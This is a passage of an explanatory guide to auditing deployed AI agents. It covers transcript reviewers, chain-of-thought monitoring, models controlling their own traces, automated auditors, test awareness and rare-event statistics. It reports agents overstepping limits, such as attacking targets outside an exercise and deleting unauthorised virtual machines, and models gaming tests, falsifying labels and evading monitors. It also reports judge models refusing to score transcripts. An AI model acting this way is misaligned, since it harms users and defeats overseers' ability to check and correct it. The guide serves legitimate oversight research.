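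An auditor can narrow the gap between planted and real cases by basing the planted ones on real incidents, having someone who hasn't seen the criterion write them, and checking whether readers can tell them from real ones. OpenAI ran a similar check on its simulated coding sessions, using a model as the judge. When shown a simulated session beside the original, the judge picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

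Planting synthetic cases may be the only way to test whether a monitor catches the worst behaviour. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and its monitor has given that grade only by mistake or to synthetic cases made to test it.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is open-source software for analysing transcripts, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the software's ready-made detectors, which look for refusals, signs that a model has recognised a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can also import transcripts from several other logging systems and check a detector against examples labelled by people.

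Dubois and colleagues used Scout to find refusals that their keyword search had missed. On 400 samples, the model-based detector reached an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The result is excellent, but the problem was fairly easy, since a refusal is usually obvious to anyone who reads the transcript. A single researcher supplied the labels it was scored against. In their guide, Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the detector in one sentence and credit the score to Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model they used.

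*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Docent as a way to find broken tasks and unexpected behaviour in agents' transcripts within minutes. The tool comes from Transluce, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI. The paper reports that some of GPT-4o's failures on the InterCode benchmark came from missing software packages, and that installing them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The improvement shows that the problem was worth finding, but not how many others Docent missed.

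Docent's recommended method has since changed. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer advises users to rely mainly on the workflow named in its title. Transluce now tells users to apply a criterion to every transcript separately and then group the results. It also offers help with turning a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the reviewer.

Reading transcripts can change what a test appears to show. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. The pass rates alone may therefore have understated both agents' abilities. AISI also used a monitor to count cheating in its tests, and treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The retailer's auditor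 should also report her counts as lower bounds.

### Searching without reading the conversations

Some operators can't let an auditor read customers' conversations, and many would rather not. Anthropic built a system for studying use without doing so and described it in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, sets out the main steps:

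1. A model notes selected features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations whose features are similar.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model checks the summary of each remaining group and grades it for privacy from 1 to 5.

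An analyst using Clio sees a description such as "customers asking to regain access to an account" but does not learn who the customers were. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people give to Claude.

The third step makes rare misbehaviour harder for an auditor to find. If the agent gave away accounts in 40 sessions and Clio put them in one group, that step would remove the group. If Clio put them among 30,000 ordinary account recoveries, the summary would presumably describe only those. A summary of what customers asked for may also omit what the agent did, unless someone chooses that as one of the features. Clio is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for finding rare misbehaviour directly. For example, a sudden doubling of account recoveries would justify asking to read a small sample of them.

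Clio also does not remove the privacy risk entirely. According to the paper, several safeguards might miss the same personal detail, and a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it, so Anthropic audits the safeguards regularly.

### What reasoning traces add

A reasoning trace helps distinguish a misreading from deliberate disregard. It can also reveal that an agent considered something improper but didn't do it, which no record of its actions would show.

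In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could read the reasoning trace of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on programming tasks. They found that this could be far more effective than examining only o3-mini's actions and answers. That summer, Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile" opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

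OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tried to measure how far monitors can rely on traces. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour. The December 2025 study used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three designs:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint to a question. The monitor must tell whether the hint affected the answer.
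- In a process test, a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps that the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor must predict it.

The score, called g-mean², is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero.

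OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned at greater length. In almost every setting, monitors that saw the models' reasoning traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. But monitorability was very low on a test of whether the traces showed that models were telling users what they wanted to hear. Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much, though OpenAI checked only two training runs.

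The study also suggests that an operator could use a smaller model that reasons for longer. It is easier to monitor and can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, but it needs more computing. An operator could also question the model after it has answered, for example by asking whether it did anything "sketchy". This improved detection, mostly because of the new reasoning trace and less because of the model's replies.

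In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a model score whether a person could follow a reasoning trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well. They say the method checks monitorability under ordinary conditions and can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

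### Can a model control its own trace?

A trace is much weaker evidence if the model can control what it writes there while still solving the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of traces in which the model followed the instruction.

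The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more training made control worse. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their traces was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It acknowledged that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention.

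The results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were much less reassuring. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures cover only question-answering tasks and traces of similar length, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 15.4%. Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier pattern. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them in training.

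Astra's traces were also less informative to monitors when nobody had asked it to hide anything. They were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned for longer, but it remained in two test environments. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. Those that saw only actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of that to flaws in the tests. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but hardly ever against a highly sensitive monitor that could see the whole session.

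These findings make one of the favourable results in the same system card harder to interpret. On the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, against 73 for Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better behaviour. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the traces, so if Astra's traces contain less incriminating material, part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests in which software or the test environment recorded what Astra did. It also advises reading the results alongside the limits of monitoring, but it doesn't estimate how much of the difference those limits explain.

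OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show the importance of audit methods that don't depend on the trace. The retailer's auditor should therefore write criteria about actions wherever possible. An incriminating trace is good reason to investigate a session, but an innocent or empty one isn't enough to clear it.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

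The reviewer and the agent may run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If the agent treats a customer's mention of "my sister's order" as permission to open the sister's account, a reviewer built on the same model may well accept that reasoning. OpenAI's monitorability tests on Astra used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor.

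Some evidence supports this concern. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which models used as graders sometimes favoured their own outputs or those of similar models. Favouring an answer isn't quite the same as overlooking misconduct, but a grader inclined to approve of familiar reasoning could do both.

The usual remedy is to use several different reviewers. CAISI's system has three different models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, then combines the scores. CAISI's description of the system includes no comparison with the best single reviewer, so it doesn't show whether the other two helped. The GPT-4o result shows that a different, weaker model can be a useful monitor, but both models in that experiment came from OpenAI. Dubois and colleagues recommend multiple models mainly to find unclear cases, and they say that much of the advice in this field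 still rests on informal experience.

The benefit of adding reviewers depends on whether they miss different cases. If three reviewers each miss 10% of cases independently, all three will miss only about one case in a thousand. But if every current model misses the same 6% of cases, adding more of these models cannot reduce the miss rate below 6%.

An auditor can use the planted cases to measure how much a second reviewer adds. The first reviewer missed 6 of 60. A second reviewer with the same sensitivity and independent errors should catch about five of those six. If the second reviewer catches only two, the pair finds 56 of 60, or 93%, which is little better than the first reviewer alone. The test can't reveal a blind spot that the reviewers share with the person who wrote the cases.

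The way the auditor combines the verdicts also matters. If she flags a session whenever any of three reviewers flags it, she keeps the cases that only one of them detects. But if each reviewer has an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 harmless sessions a month. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. If that average includes all three reviewers, the highest score from one and the lowest from the other two would average 4 at most, so the case would go unreported. Averaging reduces false alarms but can discard a case that only one reviewer detected. The auditor could send such disagreements to a person.

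She should also include some checks that don't use a language model, such as comparing each refund with the price paid, because the agent's explanations can't affect the result.

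## What does testing a live system show, and does it behave the same under test?

A log contains only situations customers have already created. Suppose the retailer in the example deployment starts selling gift cards on Monday. No past session shows what its agent does when a customer wants a refund on a spent gift card, but an auditor can find out that morning by requesting one. Tests also help with familiar situations, because the auditor knows the right answer in advance and can repeat the request until she has enough results to compare.

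Tests are limited because the situation is artificial. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. An agent may treat real customers differently because the test didn't resemble real use, or because the model recognised the test.

### Four kinds of test

| Method | How it works | What it can find | What it misses |
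|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The auditor sends the same requests, with known right answers, on a schedule | Faults that appear after a change | Anything nobody wrote a request for |
| Scripted users | A pretend customer contacts the service that real customers use | Failures involving the real tools, filters and identity checks | Rare failures, because each session takes effort and may move real money |
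| Paired inputs | The auditor sends two requests that differ in one respect | Unequal treatment that no single transcript shows | Differences that nobody thought to vary |
| Replayed traffic | A new model answers past users' messages | How often known kinds of misbehaviour are likely to occur, and some new kinds | Situations that past users never created |

A fixed test set is the easiest of these to repeat. Suppose the retailer sends its agent the same 200 requests every week. Last week it answered 190 correctly, and this week 180. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the drop could be chance, but comparing the results request by request is more informative than comparing the totals. Twelve requests that passed last week now fail, and 2 that failed now pass. If nothing had changed, a request would be as likely to switch from pass to fail as from fail to pass, and a split at least as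 uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about once in 77 weeks.

A narrow test set can still miss a fault. Anthropic measured the harm from one of the three Claude Code changes only when its engineers ran a broader set of tests. Fixed test sets also become less useful as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), models had come close to full marks on the older sets, so the company built harder ones from conversations that its existing models handled badly. Error rates on these sets are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across system cards, since its policies, graders and data change. If the retailer changes its grader, it should regrade last week's answers before comparing them with this week's.

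Scripted users test the whole system. To check the identity controls, the auditor could open two accounts, place an order from the first, then log in to the second and ask the agent to send the first account's parcel to a new address. If the agent agrees, the real filters and tools have failed along with the model. The log should mark the session as a test so that nobody counts it as an incident, but the agent must not be able to read that mark. The auditor should also own the accounts, payment cards and parcels, so that the agent's mistakes don't harm customers.

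A fixed script can't answer unexpected questions from the agent being tested, so a language model can play the customer and adapt its replies. OpenAI tests its models this way on conversations about mental health. It grades all the model's replies, not just the last, because some problems appear only in long conversations.

The system card gives an example of a test with paired inputs. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and makes the same request under each name, such as asking for a fairy tale. A model then grades the difference between the answers for harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because an earlier model had shown a lot of bias on them.

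The retailer's auditor could write each of 200 complaints in both fluent and poor English, keeping the facts the same. Suppose the agent grants refunds for 170 of the fluent complaints and 156 of the others. She should then look at the pairs with different outcomes. If only the fluent version got a refund in 18 pairs and only the other version did in 4, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. She should also check that the versions in poor English didn't leave out a detail the agent legitimately needs to approve a refund, such as the date of purchase.

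### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's name for the fourth method is deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses it to forecast a new model's behaviour:

1. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
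2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader for each known kind counts how often it occurs, and this rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders run on real conversations with the new model, to check the forecast.

The method covers one reply at a time, because nobody knows what the user would have written next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

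Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They mainly compared replay with OpenAI's fixed sets of difficult prompts. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Replay's forecasts of the rates were also typically fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

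Williams and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed substantially and for 3 of the 9 whose rate hadn't. Replay is therefore most useful for the behaviours a developer most needs to know about, though the developer can't tell beforehand which those are.

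The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

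Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. According to the full paper, the researchers fixed those forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a software change made after GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

#### The GPT-5.6 forecasts

In July 2026 OpenAI used replay for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. It predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and Sol would misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for making many comparisons. So about one in ten comparisons where nothing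 had changed could still show a significant change.

OpenAI also replayed its own staff's coding sessions. The replays predicted that Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, and monitoring of real staff use found an increase of similar size. In one real session, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted work on those.

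OpenAI did not check its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, against what happened after release, because it had changed the replay software so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. This is a serious gap, since being able to compare forecasts with real use is one of the method's main advantages over other tests. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks.

Even an accurate replay can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Replay also can't test what happens when customers start using an agent for something new, such as the retailer's gift cards.

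#### Replay by outsiders

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need realistic evidence, but developers keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

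An outsider could use this approach to look for large differences between models, but it would give only weak evidence of an exact rate. Developers usually hide their models' reasoning traces from outsiders. Hiding the traces from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though that difference was small enough to be chance. WildChat consists of ordinary chats with older versions of ChatGPT, so the results may not hold for other companies' models or for agents that use tools.

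### Automated auditors

Writing tests by hand is slow, and replay can't create new situations. An automated auditor is a language model that invents test scenarios and runs them on another model. The best-known tool of this kind is Petri, which began at Anthropic. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, describe its three parts:

- The auditor model receives a description of a behaviour to look for. It invents a situation, writes the user's messages, and makes up the tools and whatever they return.
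- The target is the model under examination. It replies and calls the tools as if they were real.
- The judge model reads the finished transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, by default from 1 to 10.

To test whether the agent would let a stranger into an account, the retailer's auditor could give Petri that question and the agent's instructions. Petri's auditor model might play a customer who has lost her phone, and invent an account record that lists a different phone number. If the agent refuses to change the number, the auditor model could claim that a medical delivery depends on it. It can repeat this hundreds of times with a different story each time.

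Petri normally tests the model and its instructions, but not the retailer's real filters or identity checks, because the auditor model makes up the tools. To test those too, the retailer could connect its live agent to a model that plays only the customer.

Petri's first purpose was to search for any scenario in which a model behaves badly. Bloom, an open-source tool that uses Petri as one component, tries to measure how often a chosen behaviour occurs, but in scenarios that a model has written to bring out that behaviour. If an agent gives away an account in 30 of 100 such scenarios, that does not mean it will do so in 300,000 of the retailer's 1,000,000 monthly sessions.

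AISI used an internal version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the findings in September 2026. The scenarios gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI made a small change to the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Reporting only one of these rates would be misleading.

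### How much do the results depend on the set-up?

To study this directly, Slater and colleagues used Petri to test coding agents for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. In harmful compliance, the agent follows a harmful instruction hidden among ordinary tasks. In reward hacking, it uses an unintended workaround on an impossible task. In sycophancy, it supports a bad change to the code because the user insists.

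Two auditor models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, making four pairs. The auditor had 60 turns to plan and carry out each audit. Depending on the condition, it received no extra material, could browse a real codebase for inspiration, or received transcripts of the target's attempts at a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for a similar behaviour. Each combination of behaviour, pair and condition had 20 runs, although two runs in one combination were too long for one of the judges.

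The extra material made a large difference to reward hacking. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 10.

| Auditor model | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok 4.5 audited itself, the score could be 1.3 or 9.1, depending on what the auditor model had read first. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, the codebase made little difference, but those scores were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

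The researchers had given the auditor models both the transcripts and the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it tests and how. When they supplied the abstract without the transcripts, most of the rise remained. The auditor models therefore seem to have learned mainly what kind of test to build, rather than what the targets' weaknesses were, although the transcripts still helped a little, especially against Grok 4.5.

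A second experiment used five reward-hacking scenarios from Kissane and colleagues at Anthropic. A library of codebases again lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but transcripts no longer raised them. Neither effect was statistically significant with the Anthropic group's grading instructions. Under those instructions, the grader answers yes or no, which can hide differences that a ten-point scale would show.

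For the other two behaviours, Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor model, giving it the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from about 3.4 to 5.0. They had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of the harmful-compliance analysis because its safeguards blocked many of the audits as a possible cybersecurity risk. The safeguards didn't block the audits when it had the codebase.

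The scores also depend on the judges. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 5, but it often refused to score the transcripts, so they averaged the scores of three open models instead: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the behaviours, which they call moderate. No people scored the transcripts, so the judges could have agreed on wrong scores.

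A low score from an automated auditor may mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor model didn't provoke it effectively. DeepSeek scored 1.7 under one auditor model and 3.9 under the other, with no extra material in either case. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. Anyone running an audit should also publish the instructions, materials and judges they used, and compare two targets only when these were the same for both. Testing the automated auditor on models with a known hidden behaviour would show whether it can detect hidden behaviour at all.

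### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2:

- They showed a transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use.
- A monitor searched the reasoning trace for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
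- Another monitor searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Trace mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
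| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The first measure shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The others show whether it raised the question itself, in writing. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the trace gives only a minimum for how often models notice. OpenAI also found the boundary between these ideas blurred in practice. It reports that in another experiment a model wrote about "the evaluation" and "the training environment" and used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

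Ordinary tests are easy to spot, and the fresh copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misjudged involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Newer models' reasoning shows awareness of being tested more often. Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments, and OpenAI includes the results in its system card. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. Astra's reasoning traces are also shorter and often leave things out, so its actual awareness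 may be higher.

However, rates from different tests aren't comparable. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, most awareness scores were at the bottom of the scale, even though a model had invented the scenarios the targets faced.

### Does recognising a test change the behaviour?

A model may notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The audit result is misleading only if noticing the test changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI calls one form of this change "oversight gaming", which means acting on thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure.

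OpenAI has a monitor read the model's trace and judge whether thoughts about being tested led to the action. Williams and colleagues report that awareness seemed to influence decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that this method can't establish cause. The grader can come up in a trace just before an action that the model would have taken anyway.

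Comparing runs also gives evidence about whether awareness of being tested affects the results. On the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model's trace showed such awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. If Astra had looked better only because it behaved well when it wrote about being tested, excluding those tasks should have narrowed the gap. Awareness that Astra didn't write down could still have affected the result.

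The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in replay with its behaviour in real use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions through GPT-5.4 itself, the model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original sessions. This suggests that the replay didn't change common kinds of misbehaviour much. The result can't show the same for rare kinds, or for tests that are easier to recognise.

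Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's tests, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they weren't real, the test overstated the danger to real ones. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted scope. So a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is being tested is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. AISI was still running experiments on how much Astra's behaviour depended on believing it was in a simulation.

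In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had only four business days with Astra, although at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

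The retailer's auditor could use paired inputs to check whether signs of a test change the agent's behaviour. She would send it 1,000 requests from impostors, half with an obvious clue that they were tests, such as a customer called "Test User 7", and half with an ordinary name. If the agent gave in to 2 of the 500 obvious fakes and 15 of the 500 others, the clue almost certainly changed its behaviour. If it gave in equally often to both, she would know only that this clue made no measurable difference, because the agent might have recognised both groups as tests from something else they shared.

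### Making tests more realistic

Replay has so far been the most successful way to make a test look like real use, because most of the conversation is real. For ordinary chats, GPT-5.2 was no more likely to label a replayed conversation as a test than a real one.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model make up the tools' responses, with four aids:

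- The original session, so that an identical tool call can return the original result.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A database of past tool calls and the responses to them.
- Read-only access to network services.

Williams and colleagues measured realism with the same kind of judge test that OpenAI later used on Astra's simulated sessions. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so part of the gain may not carry over to other judges or sessions. In later replays judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42% for Sol's own sessions and about the same for Astra's.

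The results for Astra leave some doubt about whether replay still hides the test from newer models. Awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's replayed sessions but in only 0.76% of the original ones. OpenAI notes that several models produced the original sessions, so the difference may come from Astra rather than the replay. It prefers the judge's results as evidence, and reports that metagaming was about equally common in replay and real use. But the judge's choices show what GPT-5.6 Sol could detect, and Astra may notice things that Sol doesn't. Measuring awareness in Astra's own real sessions after release would be a better check.

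Real code can make an automated auditor's scenarios more realistic. Slater and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that a library of codebases had this effect in Petri. In Slater and colleagues' own experiments, the judges' realism ratings were mostly high already, and adding a codebase changed them little. They rose clearly in only two cases, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5, both for reward hacking with Grok 4.5 as the auditor model. Those were also the two cases in which the codebase sharply reduced the behaviour.

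Slater and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may cheat less when the work looks real, in which case the older, less realistic tests exaggerated the problem. Or the codebase may have limited the auditor model to a situation where cheating was harder to provoke. The experiment can't distinguish these, so it is unclear whether the more realistic audit was more accurate or just weaker.

The retailer has an advantage here because it can run scripted customers on its live service, where the tools, filters and records are real and only the customers are fake. The agent could still recognise the test if ten accounts opened on the same day, had never bought anything and all wrote in perfect paragraphs. To make this less likely, the auditor can first make some ordinary purchases from the accounts, model the messages on real complaints, and spread the sessions over several weeks.

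## How rare a behaviour can an audit find?

Suppose the retailer's agent hands an account to an impostor in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, or 100 times a month. An auditor reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random. Each has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is 0.9999^1000, or 90.5%. She therefore has only a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one case, even if she never overlooks anything.

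The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case for other rates and larger samples.

| Real rate | Cases a month | 1,000 sessions | 30,000 sessions | 300,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 26% |

At three minutes a session, 1,000 sessions take 50 hours to read and 300,000 take 15,000 hours. People reading sessions at random can therefore find behaviour that occurs once in a thousand sessions, but they need help to find anything much rarer.

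### What a clean sample rules out

If the auditor finds nothing in n sessions, the rate may still be above zero, but she can rule out rates that would probably have produced a case. At a rate of p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)^n. She looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

*p ≈ 3/n*

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300,000 clean sessions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If she finds one case, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

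The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

The 95% is how often the method gives a limit above the true rate, not the probability that the true rate is below this particular limit. That probability also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can mislead when people reuse them in later calculations. Suppose the auditor looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, finds none, and can rule out more than 10 cases a month of each. If the retailer adds up the limits and budgets for 200 cases a month, it is treating the highest plausible rate of each kind as the expected rate.

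Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, considers the harder task of telling a given failure rate from half that rate. AdvBench, a widely used safety test, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would do so 77% of the time, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes them. An auditor would need about 460,000 sessions without a failure to favour a rate of 1 in 200,000 over 1 in 100,000 by ten to one. But 458 are enough to favour 1 in 200 over 1 in 100, so small tests are useful for common problems.

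These calculations work only if the report states what the auditor counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One Anthropic result was a count of tasks that the model could try 30 times each, and in a Gemini report the model had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task. Readers can't simply use such task counts as n in the rule of three. A bare "0%" is even less useful, because it may be a small rate rounded down.

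### Missed cases and false alarms

A detector can check every session, but it misses some of the real cases. If its sensitivity is s, the limit becomes

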